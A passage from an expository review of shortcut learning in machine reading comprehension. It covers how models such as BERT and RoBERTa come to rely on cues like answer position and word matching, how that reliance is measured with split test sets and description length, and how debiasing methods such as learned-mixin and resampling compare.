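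They also tested how large a network each version requires. Pre-training many BERTs of different sizes would have taken too much computation, so they masked part of each word's final vector and counted how many of its numbers, or hidden units, BERT needed. To reach 91 F1 on QWM-Para, it needed 96 units for the shortcut version and 384 for the challenging one. With 48 units, it could already find where Brazil's president lives when the passage named only one place. When the passage also named the Monumental Axis, BERT gave that as the answer until all its units were available.

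Both measures have weaknesses. The masking affects only the last layer, so every "smaller" BERT keeps the rest of the network at full size. The two versions also differ in more than the shortcut. Shortcut passages in QWM-Para are shorter because the researchers deleted sentences from them, and those in SpM-Para contain the answer twice. Some of the difference in effort may come from having less text to search or more chances to be right.

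When a model trained on the shortcut and challenging versions of questions together, the gap between its test scores on the two widened quickly at the start in every setting. BiDAF's score on the shortcut questions of QWM-Para rose steeply in the first 300 steps. With 90% shortcut questions in training, it then stayed around 85 for the next 800 steps, while the score on challenging questions hardly moved. With 10% shortcut questions, the gap peaked at 27 points and narrowed to 24 as the score on challenging questions passed 60.

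Lai and colleagues attribute this to how training works. Gradient descent makes whichever change lowers the loss fastest, and early in training that change is learning the shortcut. If most questions then have a low loss, the few unsolved ones affect the model's updates too little for it to learn anything harder. The curves fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly, for instance by withholding the shortcut questions until the model had learned to handle paraphrases.

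A 24-point gap looks strange for a model trained mostly on challenging questions, but guessing probably explains much of it. A model that picks any person for a "who" question is always right when the passage names one person, and right about half the time when it names two. To prevent such guessing, Lai and colleagues made a variant of QWM-Para with names, times and places replaced at random, so that the answer to a "who" question might be "America". After training on only the challenging questions of this variant, BiDAF and BERT did about equally well on the shortcut and challenging versions. The gap still grew as the share of shortcut questions in training increased. Guessing therefore explains part of the original gap, but it doesn't fully explain why the gap grows with the share of shortcut questions.

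### When several shortcuts fit the data

A typical SQuAD question may have more than one shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues compared three:

- answer position, where the answer is in the first sentence;
- word matching, where it is in the sentence most similar to the question;
- type matching, where it is the only named entity of its type.

To find out which of the three shortcuts a model tends to learn, they trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base only on examples where all three lead to the correct answer. They then tested the models on examples where only one does. A model that has learned to rely on position should do well when only position works and badly when only type matching works.

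Both models relied more on answer position than on the other two shortcuts throughout training, on both SQuAD and Natural Questions. Their scores on examples where only position worked rose sharply within the first several hundred steps. The other two shortcuts still had some influence, since the models scored higher when one of them worked than when no shortcut did.

On multiple-choice questions, the shortcut that models relied on most changed during training. Shinoda and colleagues compared reliance on words shared by an answer option and the text with reliance on a telltale word, one that appears unusually often in correct options. In RACE, a set of English exam questions, that word is "and". Models relied more on shared words at first, but more on the telltale word by the end of training. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to detect shared words from the start, because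 attention compares words with one another, but needs hundreds of steps to learn a correlation specific to one dataset.

### Two measures of learnability

Shinoda and colleagues studied the loss landscape to find out why training favors the position shortcut when all three shortcuts fit the training data equally well. BERT-base has about 110 million adjustable numbers, and each possible setting of them has some loss. If we picture the settings as places on a map and the loss as the height of the ground, training moves downhill.

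For each shortcut, researchers trained a model on examples where only that shortcut works, to find parameter settings at which the model uses it. They then varied those settings along two random directions and calculated the loss at each point on examples where all three shortcuts work. The loss was lower and flatter around the settings for the position shortcut than around those for the other two. When a low-loss region is wide and flat, many different settings give almost the same low loss, so training is more likely to end up there. But the researchers compared the shapes by eye, along only two directions in a space of 110 million parameters, and the shapes matched the order of preference only roughly.

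Their other measure, minimum description length, gives a number. It is the number of bits needed to send someone the correct answers when that person already has the questions and passages. Shinoda and colleagues estimated it by feeding the examples to a model in growing blocks. Before each new block, they trained the model from scratch on all the earlier ones and had it predict the answers in the new one. The total is

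L = Σₙ −log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ)

where xₙ is a question with its passage, yₙ is the correct answer and p is the probability from the model trained on the earlier blocks. An answer with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and an answer with a probability of 1/8 costs three. If a model can pick up a shortcut from a few examples, the later answers are cheap and the total is low.

The table gives the totals in thousands of bits for training sets where only one shortcut works. Figures for the two datasets aren't comparable, because the SQuAD sets have 1,400 examples and the Natural Questions sets have 4,000.

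| Shortcut that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

On Natural Questions, position is clearly the easiest shortcut to learn. On SQuAD, BERT's description lengths for position and word matching are close, while RoBERTa's is shortest for word matching. RoBERTa still relied more on position when all three shortcuts gave the right answer, so description length does not fully predict which shortcut a model will use.

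The totals may also partly reflect how hard the questions are. When type matching is the only shortcut that works, the answer is neither in the first sentence nor in the sentence most similar to the question. Such questions would probably be harder even for a model that used no shortcuts.

### How many anti-shortcut examples are enough?

Shinoda and colleagues then asked how many anti-shortcut examples it takes to stop a model from favouring a shortcut. They kept the training set at 5,000 questions for SQuAD and 4,000 for RACE, and raised the share of anti-shortcut examples from 0% to 100%. The table shows the share at which BERT-base did equally well on both kinds of test question.

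| Shortcut | Dataset | Anti-shortcut share for equal scores | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position | SQuAD | 70% | 3,500 |
| Telltale word | RACE | 80% | 3,200 |
| Overlap with the text | RACE | 90% | 3,600 |
| Word matching | SQuAD | unequal at almost every share | – |
| Type matching | SQuAD | unequal at almost every share | – |

Raising the share of anti-shortcut examples beyond these points made the models worse on the shortcut examples. In both datasets, the shortcut that models were more likely to learn needed the smaller share, and Shinoda and colleagues conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need fewer anti-shortcut examples.

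In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) found that a network needs more evidence against a spurious cue when the cue is easier to learn than the real feature. They trained a small network to classify sequences of ten numbers. The real feature always determined the correct label, and the cue, the presence of the number 2, usually came with it. They then added training sequences that had the cue without the real feature. When the real feature was equally simple, the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors once these sequences made up 0.1% of the training data. When the real feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the network still failed even when they made up a large share.

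Lovering and colleagues repeated the test with pre-trained models on 20 sets of generated English sentences. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The easier the grammatical feature was to extract compared with the cue, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. For BERT, the rank correlation was −0.82, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

The two results probably differ because the studies set different targets. Lovering and colleagues looked for the point where a model gets almost everything right, on tasks where that is possible. Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on two groups of questions, and one group may be inherently harder. For answer position, the groups seem about equally hard, since BERT scores the same on both after training on all of SQuAD. For type matching, every anti-shortcut example has at least two candidates of the right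 type, so these questions are harder even for a careful reader. Equal scores would therefore require training that makes the model worse on the easier group.

Another likely reason is that position has nothing to do with why an answer is correct, so a model can stop using it without losing accuracy, but it still has to compare the words of the question with those of the passage to find the right sentence. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) provides some support from small networks trained on artificial data. As the correlation between an irrelevant cue and the label weakened, the cue became harder to recover from the network's vectors. A cue that the network needed to work out the label stayed easy to recover even when it no longer predicted the label on its own.

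On this interpretation, the position shortcut needs fewer anti-shortcut examples because it is dispensable, and the fact that it is also easy to learn may be a coincidence. The data cannot show whether this is right, because they cover only five shortcuts in two different tasks.

### From constructed datasets to ordinary ones

For answer position, random placement is a more natural standard than an even split, so a share of 70% is not as high as it sounds. In a five-sentence passage, an answer placed at random would fall outside the first sentence 80% of the time. SQuAD is already close to the balance point. Based on Ko and colleagues' count of first-sentence answers, about 68% of its training examples are anti-shortcut examples for position.

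Ordinary SQuAD training therefore already prevents models from learning the position shortcut, the one they prefer most in the constructed sets. Balancing the training data failed to remove word matching and type matching, which models preferred less than position. Shinoda and colleagues' preference test shows what a model learns when a cue works for every training example. To predict the effect of ordinary training, we also need to know how often the cue fails in the ordinary training data.

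*Look to the Right* compares training on ordinary and constructed data for another cue, the distance between the answer and the nearest word that the passage shares with the question. BERT-base trained on all of SQuAD scored 90 to 92 F1 when the answer was one or two words from a shared word, and about 82 when it was three or more words away. The researchers then trained BERT only on the 30,003 examples where the answer is next to a shared word. This model still scored about 90 on test questions of that kind, but only 66 when the answer was three or more words away.

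The skewed training set widened the gap from roughly 10 points to 24. Having fewer examples can't explain much of this, since the score on adjacent answers fell by less than two points. After ordinary training, BERT also does best at the distances most common in the training data. But distant answers may be harder for people as well, so it is unclear how much of the original 10-point gap comes from the shortcut.

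Natural language inference provides a clearer example from ordinary data. Lovering and colleagues describe work by McCoy and colleagues (2019), who found that BERT, after training on a large inference dataset, treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the sentences contain the same words. BERT learned this rule from training data in which 90% of the examples with this kind of overlap were labeled "entailment", even though the other 10% contradicted it.

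For span extraction, the constructed datasets are better evidence that this mechanism exists than of how large its effect is. Lai and colleagues found that a model learns less about paraphrasing as shortcut questions become more common in its training data, but nobody has labelled SQuAD in a way that would show how common such questions are there. Mikula and colleagues found that models trained on different question-answering datasets rely on the same cues to a comparable degree, so the problem is not confined to SQuAD.

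### Larger models and more pre-training

Making a network deeper can increase its reliance on shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one of their artificial datasets, the proper feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias grew with depth, while linear models were relatively unbiased. These were small networks without pre-training, so the result may not hold for language models.

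*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined much larger models, the Tülu 3 family of generative models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three were fine-tuned on the same examples, which contained accidental patterns. For instance, the models learned to leave out the usual introductory sentence before code when a request contained "Write a Python function". All three learned such patterns, the smallest most consistently, but the effect did not shrink steadily with size. These patterns concern the style of a response, which is a different matter from choosing a wrong answer from a passage.

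Fine-tuning with rewards instead of labelled answers does not seem to solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends Lovering and colleagues' work to models trained this way and reports the same bias towards features that are easier to extract.

The benefit of more pre-training is clearer. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but more pre-training. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, it did better than BERT on examples where none of the three shortcuts worked, even though all three worked on every example in its fine-tuning set. The difference must come from what RoBERTa learned before fine-tuning.

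Warstadt and colleagues measured this effect by pre-training RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and comparing them with the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pre-trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 sentence-classification tasks, each solvable with either of two rules. In one task, every training sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". They then tested the models on sentences with only one of the two features to see which rule each model had learned.

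Most of the models could detect the grammatical features when the task required it, even after little pre-training, but they followed the superficial rule when either rule would work. Only RoBERTa-base leaned towards the grammatical rules, and even it often followed the superficial one. Models needed far more text to learn to prefer a feature than to recognise it.

Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a few training examples with ones that contradicted the superficial rule. The models pre-trained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples contradicted the superficial one. Those pre-trained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pre-trained on 1 million never fully switched. These shares are much smaller than the 70% for answer position, but the tasks are much simpler than answering questions, and the test does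 not require equal scores on two groups of questions.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about language inference and paraphrase recognition. Pre-trained models did better than others on examples where a spurious correlation fails because they generalised from the few such examples in their training data. When those examples were scarce, pre-trained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

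RoBERTa-base sometimes chose the grammatical rule without seeing any counterexamples to the shortcut, so pre-training can be enough. Warstadt and colleagues expect this to be harder for tasks such as inference, where the proper rule combines grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world, and a model would probably need far more text to prefer it.

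## Measuring and reducing reliance on known shortcuts

Researchers can measure how much an ordinarily trained model relies on a shortcut by splitting an existing test set into questions where the shortcut leads to the answer and questions where it doesn't. A model that relies on the shortcut should do worse on the second group. This method requires no new questions or altered passages. It can also check whether debiasing worked, because the performance gap between the two groups should shrink if a model stops using the shortcut.

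### Splitting the test set

Mikula and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that works for any shortcut a program can detect:

1. Give every test question a number that describes the shortcut. For closeness to question words, it is the number of words between the answer and the nearest question word in the passage.
2. Choose a threshold and split the questions. For closeness, the threshold was seven words, which put 1,651 of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set into the group where BERT-base did worse.
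3. Run the model on both groups and compare its exact-match scores.

Mikula and colleagues report the gap, in percentage points, between a model's scores where the shortcut works and where it fails. Štefánik and colleagues, who used the same program, report the relative drop. If a hypothetical model gets 90% right where the shortcut works and 72% where it fails, the gap is 18 points and the relative drop is (90 − 72) / 90, or 20%. The choice of measure matters when comparing a strong model with a weak one, because a 10-point gap is a relative drop of 11% for a model that scores 90% where the shortcut works and 20% for one that scores 50%.

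A gap can also arise by chance, so Mikula and colleagues use bootstrapping. They draw 800 questions at random from each group, score the model on them and repeat this 100 times to get a range of plausible scores. They drop the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores, then subtract the top of the lower-scoring group's range from the bottom of the higher-scoring group's. In the example, the ranges would be about 88–92% and 69–75%, so the measured gap would be 13 points instead of 18. This estimate is cautious enough that a real gap of about four points could disappear.

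The choice of threshold could instead inflate the result, because Mikula and colleagues try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the largest gap, which may be partly due to chance.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. If a new training method lowers the model's score from 90% to 78% where the shortcut works and leaves it at 72% elsewhere, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 6, but the model has only become worse. Mikula and colleagues therefore report the lower of the two scores alongside the gap.

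### Are the other questions just harder?

The questions where a shortcut fails may simply be harder for everyone. SQuAD's development set has answers from three annotators, so Mikula and colleagues could measure the same gap for people by comparing the annotators' answers. They found a considerable human gap for only one of their seven shortcuts, answer length, probably because it is harder to decide where a long answer should start and end. Most models' gaps on that shortcut were about as large as the human one. For the other six shortcuts, difficulty for people explains little of the models' gaps.

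The control has limits. Mikula and colleagues report the smallest gap they found among the annotators, which maximizes the share of a model's gap attributed to the shortcut. Questions that are equally easy for people could also differ in difficulty for a model that uses no shortcut, for example because it handles long distances in text poorly.

By this measure, models with more pre-training generally relied less on shortcuts than BERT-base did. Increasing model size helped most, with the gap shrinking by an average of 1.2 points from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large. FLAN-T5, a generative model trained on more than 1,800 tasks, came close to the human level, but those tasks included SQuAD. T0, a similar model not trained on SQuAD, was affected by the shortcuts more than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD were.

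### Do scores on other datasets reveal shortcuts?

Testing for each shortcut separately is laborious, and researchers more often score a model on out-of-distribution data, which differs in source or kind from the training data. A model trained on SQuAD that also does well on trivia questions presumably isn't relying on quirks of SQuAD, but it may be relying on shortcuts that also work on the trivia questions.

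Štefánik and colleagues checked this by ranking ten models trained on SQuAD in two ways. Five of the models were among the thirty most downloaded for question answering on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and the researchers chose the others to cover the popular model families. One ranking used the models' scores on other datasets. The other used their relative drops on five shortcuts:

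- question-word distance, or how close the answer is to a word from the question;
- entity match, or how many named entities in the passage are of the type the question asks for;
- keyword match, or how similar the answer's words are to the question's, with rare words counting for more;
- shared words, or how many words the question and the passage have in common;
- answer length.

Mikula and colleagues' other two shortcuts are the answer's position in the passage and its position relative to the question's subject. Štefánik and colleagues left them out because few of the models showed a significant drop on them. The result for position in the passage fits Ko and colleagues' finding that BERT, after training on all of SQuAD, had similar scores wherever the answer appeared.

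To compare two rankings, Štefánik and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which looks at every pair of models. Ten models make 45 pairs. A pair agrees if the same model is ahead in both rankings, and disagrees if the order is reversed. Without ties, the correlation is

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and around 0 for unrelated rankings. A tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, and it makes the divisor slightly smaller. For Natural Questions, 24 pairs agree, 20 disagree and one is tied, so the correlation is (24 − 20) / 44.5, or 0.09.

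The table compares each dataset's ranking with the models' average rank on the shortcuts. The pair counts and the correlations without answer length were calculated from each model's published scores. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its average relative drop on SQuAD's shortcuts.

| Dataset | Disagreeing pairs | Correlation | Correlation without answer length | Drop after training on it (%) |
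|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 5 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD's own test questions | 6 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 16 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 16.21 |
| Natural Questions | 20 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 3.22 |

Two of these correlations differ between the paper's figure (0.81 for TriviaQA and 0.76 for AdversarialQA) and its table (0.87 and 0.78). Recalculating both from the models' individual scores gives the figure's values, so the table is probably wrong. TriviaQA has the highest correlation in both the figure and the table.

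Scores on Natural Questions and SearchQA reveal very little about which models rely on shortcuts. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would have a correlation between −0.25 and 0.25 about two-thirds of the time, so neither dataset's correlation with reliance on shortcuts is clearly different from chance. Scores on SQuAD's own test questions were a better guide to robustness, even though those questions come from the same source as the training data. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of Natural Questions and SearchQA is the cause. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and Natural Questions passages contain references, so a score may mostly reflect how well a model handles those.

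TriviaQA's lead over SQuAD is much less secure, because it amounts to two of 45 pairs of models. It also depends on answer length, which accounts for about half of the models' average drop. Answer length is the only shortcut for which Mikula and colleagues found a considerable gap in people too, and Štefánik and colleagues do not subtract a human gap. If answer length is excluded, SQuAD's own questions rank the models better than TriviaQA does.

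Much of the high correlation could also come from larger models being better at everything, rather than from the datasets' ability to detect shortcuts. The large versions of ELECTRA, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5 take the first four places both on TriviaQA and in the shortcut ranking. Among those four, the two rankings agree on the order of two pairs, disagree on three and tie on one. TriviaQA can separate strong models from weak ones, but it does not help in choosing among the strong ones, which is the choice people usually face. The large ELECTRA relied least on shortcuts, with an average drop of 3.61%, but it scored highest on only one of the five outside datasets, SearchQA. Choosing the top scorer on Natural Questions would have meant using T5-Large, which had a drop of 4.65%.

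### Shortcuts shared between datasets

A dataset that is useful for testing may be a bad one to train on. RoBERTa-large had a drop of 15.28% after training on TriviaQA, almost five times as large as the 3.17% after training on SQuAD. (The same paper gives 3.93% for RoBERTa-large trained on SQuAD in its list of individual models, perhaps because that average covers five shortcuts and the training comparison covers seven.)

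All of these drops were measured on SQuAD's questions, where a model trained on TriviaQA is likely to be less accurate overall. When the starting score is lower, the same drop in points is larger in relative terms. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Mikula and colleagues measured the gap in points and still found every one of SQuAD's shortcuts magnified in a model trained on TriviaQA.

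Štefánik and colleagues found that AdversarialQA was the only alternative to SQuAD as training data that reduced reliance on every shortcut with a gap larger than the human one. The reduction was significant for only three of the seven shortcuts. The same cues evidently work in datasets built by different people in different ways. A higher score on a second dataset may therefore mean that a model reads better or that it has become better at using a shortcut both datasets allow.

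### Training alongside a model of the shortcut

Researchers can try to train a model not to use a known shortcut. They can't simply delete the cue, because cues such as words shared by the question and the passage are also part of the proper evidence. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) instead gives the shortcut to a separate model, so that the main model gains nothing by learning it.

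They first build a bias-only model, which can use nothing except the shortcut. They then train the main model as half of a team with it. If the main model gives candidate *i* a probability of pᵢ and the bias-only model gives it bᵢ, the team's probability is

p̂ᵢ = pᵢ·bᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ·bⱼ

The training loss depends on the combined prediction of the main model and the bias-only model, but training changes only the main model. In span extraction, the researchers combine the predictions separately for the start and end of the answer. After training, they use the main model alone.

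In an invented dataset, every question has two candidate answers, and a shortcut picks the correct one in 90% of the training examples. The bias-only model gives the shortcut's choice a probability of 0.9 and the other candidate 0.1. If the main model is undecided and gives each candidate 0.5, multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.05, which normalize to team probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows the average loss for three main models, trained alone or as part of the team.

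| What the main model does | Loss when trained alone | Loss as part of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both candidates 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Copies the shortcut | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Gives the correct answer 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A model trained alone can halve its loss by copying the shortcut. When it is combined with a bias-only model during training, the bias-only model already provides that benefit. If the main model copies the shortcut too, the combined prediction is far too confident when the shortcut is wrong, and the loss rises from 0.33 to 0.45. The main model can lower the loss only by finding the correct answer another way.

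Clark and colleagues justify multiplying the probabilities mathematically by assuming that the shortcut and the rest of the text are independent given the correct answer. They used an artificial natural language inference dataset with three labels to show what can go wrong when this assumption fails. They added a marker that usually matched the label, and a second marker that indicated whether the first was reliable or random. When the first marker was random, an unbiased model would give the label it pointed to a probability of about 33%. The model trained together with the bias-only model gave it 22.5%. It was still reacting to the marker, because it had learned to lower that label's probability to cancel out the bias-only model's mistakes.

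Their improved version, learned-mixin, lets the main model decide for each example how much weight the bias-only model gets:

p̂ᵢ ∝ pᵢ·bᵢ^g(x)

If g(x) is 1, this is the original formula, and if it is 0, the bias-only model has no influence. In the artificial dataset, g(x) was almost exactly 0 when the marker was random and about 1.9 otherwise. The probability of the marker's label was 34.5%, close to the unbiased value. But the main model can set g(x) near 0 everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss when the weighted bias-only model spreads its probability evenly over the candidates.

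### Results on misleading sentences

For SQuAD, Clark and colleagues used a bias-only model that scores each sentence by its word overlap with the question, giving more weight to rare words. Every word within a sentence gets the same score. They tested the main model, a version of BiDAF, on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences without training it on any. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training method | AddSent | AddOneSent | Original passages |
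|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Less weight on examples the shortcut solves | 42.7 | 53.8 | 80.5 |
| Multiplied probabilities | 44.4 | 55.7 | 78.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 42.0 | 53.5 | 80.5 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 48.3 | 58.3 | 74.1 |

The best method gained about six points on AddSent and lost about as many on the original passages. The trade-off was better when the bias-only model ignored numbers and pronouns, with the main model scoring 51.8 on AddSent and 75.9 on the original passages. But Clark and colleagues chose that version because AddSent's sentences never repeat the question's numbers or pronouns, so the method was fitted to the test. They also tuned the penalty's strength on the test questions because no suitable development set existed, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. Without the penalty, learned-mixin did not help, because the average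 weight on the bias-only model was close to 0.

The drop on ordinary questions is expected, because a shortcut that usually works helps on them. Clark and colleagues also attribute the drop to the main model learning little from examples that the bias-only model already solves, which leaves less useful training data. Ideally, they write, a model would have to solve those examples too, but without the shortcut.

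Debiasing lowered the score on ordinary questions less in a test of answer type. Clark and colleagues removed all questions about places from TriviaQA's training data, then tested the model on questions about places. The bias-only model used only the types of the named entities in the passage, so it learned that places were never the answer. Learned-mixin with the penalty raised exact match on those questions from 41.2% to 47.8%, while the score on the ordinary development questions fell from 59.3% to 57.7%. When they removed questions about people instead, the gain was smaller, from 39.7% to 44.4%.

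### Debiasing against answer position

For answer position, the bias-only model doesn't have to be a neural network, because Ko and colleagues could count how often the training answers fall in each position. Every answer in their skewed training set was in the first sentence, so this count gave each word there a value of 1 and every other word 0.

The main model can still learn to read when it is trained in combination with this count. Because the count already favours the first sentence, the main model doesn't have to learn that preference, but it still has to use the question to choose among the words in that sentence. That ability should carry over to answers elsewhere in the passage. The table gives BERT's F1 on SQuAD's development set after training on the 28,263 skewed examples with different methods. The last row is for training on the same number of examples drawn at random.

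| Training method | Answer in first sentence | Answer in a later sentence | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.48 |
| Position numbers randomly changed | 80.7 | 34.6 | 50.49 |
| Multiplied probabilities | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.24 |
| Learned-mixin | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.64 |
| Sentences shuffled in training passages | – | – | 81.90 |
| Random examples, no debiasing | – | – | 85.06 |

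Learned-mixin recovered most of the performance lost to the skewed training, and the score on first-sentence answers hardly changed. Simply multiplying the probabilities achieved very little, probably because Ko and colleagues used the values 1 and 0 directly as the logarithms of the bias-only probabilities. This multiplied the probability of a word in the first sentence by only e¹, or about 2.7, compared with words elsewhere. The answer was always in the first sentence in the training data, so the main model could still lower the loss a great deal by favouring that sentence. With learned-mixin, the weight averaged 7.42, which multiplies the probability by about 1,700, so the main model could hardly lower the loss any further by favouring the first sentence.

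The count also has to match the shortcut closely. When Ko and colleagues counted answers by exact word position instead of by sentence, learned-mixin scored only 38.59. They attribute the low score to a weak signal, because the count was spread over many positions.

Debiasing also worked when all the training answers were in the second sentence, raising BERT's score from 43.14 to 80.36. It was much less successful on NewsQA, where BERT scored 27.99 after training on examples with first-sentence answers, 44.50 when debiasing was added, and 69.94 after training on the full dataset.

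Shuffling the sentences in training passages did as well on SQuAD as the best debiasing method, and it needs no bias-only model. But shuffling damages passages in which one sentence depends on another, as Ko and colleagues point out. It also removes only the part of the cue that depends on sentence order.

These results come from an extreme case that the researchers created. When they applied learned-mixin to BERT's training on all of SQuAD, the score fell from 88.63 to 88.44, since there was no reliance on answer position to correct. The extreme case shows that debiasing can keep a model from relying on a strong shortcut, but not how much debiasing helps when a model uses several weaker ones at once.

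### Three debiasing methods compared

Mikula and colleagues tested debiasing under more ordinary conditions. They trained BERT-base on SQuAD with three methods, applying each method to one shortcut at a time:

- Resampling repeats training examples from the smaller of the two groups until both are equally common. It needs no bias-only model.
- Learned-mixin is Clark and colleagues' method.
- Confidence regularisation trains the model to imitate the probabilities of an ordinarily trained BERT, but makes these less confident on examples that a bias-only model finds easy.

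Only resampling reduced the gap for every shortcut it was applied to. Learned-mixin reduced the gap most on average but often lowered accuracy on SQuAD itself. Mikula and colleagues found that confidence regularisation sometimes widened the gap, by 1.1 points for question-word distance and 0.9 points for shared words.

Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can also increase its reliance on others. Mikula and colleagues measured the gaps for the remaining shortcuts in the cases where each method worked best on its own target. These gaps grew by an average of 0.31 points with confidence regularisation, 0.38 with resampling and 0.6 with learned-mixin. The changes are small, and each comes from a single training run, but they are what we would expect if a model that loses one easy cue partly replaces it with another.

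The methods had quite different effects on other datasets. The table gives the change in F1 compared with ordinary training, averaged over the six shortcuts for which Mikula and colleagues report results.

| Training method | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (F1) | 29.8 | 67.8 | 46.1 |
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Learned-mixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 |
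| Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 |

Confidence regularisation is the best method by these scores and learned-mixin is the worst, although learned-mixin reduced the gaps most. When confidence regularisation was used to remove the question-word distance shortcut, it raised the score on Natural Questions by 7.5 points but made the model more dependent on that shortcut, so reduced reliance can't explain the gain. The model may have become better at using a cue that Natural Questions shares with SQuAD, or imitating a trained BERT's less confident probabilities may help with unfamiliar text in general. Mikula and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their results don't rule out the second.

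The methods differ mostly on Natural Questions. In Štefánik and colleagues' study, the ranking of models on that dataset was almost unrelated to their reliance on shortcuts. The ranking on AdversarialQA was much more closely related to it, but none of the three methods made a noticeable difference on that dataset on average.

The comparison may be unfair to learned-mixin, because that method is sensitive to the bias-only model. Clark and colleagues designed a bias-only model for each shortcut. Mikula and colleagues wanted one recipe for all of them, so they trained a copy of BERT's network from scratch on the examples where the shortcut works. This model often gave its answers probabilities close to 1, and they had to scale the probabilities down. They tuned the settings on question-word distance and reused them for the other shortcuts, and both learned-mixin and confidence regularisation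 did best on question-word distance. Retuning a method for every shortcut is slow, particularly as each training run took several times as long as ordinary training.

### Shortcuts that nobody has listed

The split-test measure and these debiasing methods require someone to name the shortcut first. A model with no gap on any of seven shortcuts may depend on an eighth. Mikula and colleagues added two to the list, the number of suitable named entities and the answer's position relative to the question's subject, after noticing them in models' errors, and there are probably more. The split-test measure also requires a program that can split the questions by shortcut. A program can easily count the words between an answer and a question word, but it can't easily find all the questions that a model could answer from general knowledge without the passage.

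*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* describes several attempts to debias a model without specifying the shortcut in advance. They replace the bias-only model with a weak model. Sanh and colleagues (2021) use a network with too few parameters to learn much, and Utama and colleagues (2020) use a model with too little training. These methods rely on the weak model learning mostly shortcuts, which is plausible because models pick up cues such as answer position early in training. Sanh and colleagues tested their method on SQuAD, but the survey found little other work of this kind in reading comprehension.

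The assumption may not hold for every question, because a weak model also learns easy but legitimate cues, such as choosing a person for a "who" question or looking for a sentence about the right topic. Debiasing would then discourage the main model from using some of the right evidence as well as the shortcuts. A weak model also can't reveal shortcuts that only a strong network can learn.

Researchers can also train a model to mark the words or sentences that justify its answer. This requires labels for the evidence but no list of shortcuts. It helped one of Jiang and Bansal's models resist fake documents, but the survey reports mixed results elsewhere. Howard Chen and colleagues (2022) found that models trained to predict such evidence were not reliably more robust to attacks across five datasets, including SQuAD. Ho and colleagues (2023) found that training on intermediate reasoning steps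 made models rely less on position in 2WikiMultiHopQA but not in part of HotpotQA. A model can learn to mark the right sentence as a separate task without using that sentence to choose its answer.

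## Generative language models answering from a passage

A span-extraction model can only return words that are in the passage, while a generative model writes its answer one word piece at a time from its whole vocabulary. The generative model can therefore also use knowledge stored in its weights during training. If asked when the Scholastic journal came out, it might answer "September 1876" because it connected "came out" with "began", because the passage contains only one date, or because its training data included an article on the magazine, in which case it didn't use the passage.

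Models sometimes need to answer from memory because some questions require outside knowledge. But someone who gives a model a new contract and asks about the notice period wants the figure in that contract. A model that answers with the usual figure will be right only if the contract uses it.

Withholding the passage shows which questions a model can answer from memory, but not where its answers come from when it has the passage. To find out, researchers have changed facts in the passage and intervened in the network.

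### Which parts of the network copy from the passage

A circuit is a set of network components that together produce a particular behaviour. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for two circuits in each of three generative models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3), one for answering from the passage and one for answering from memory.

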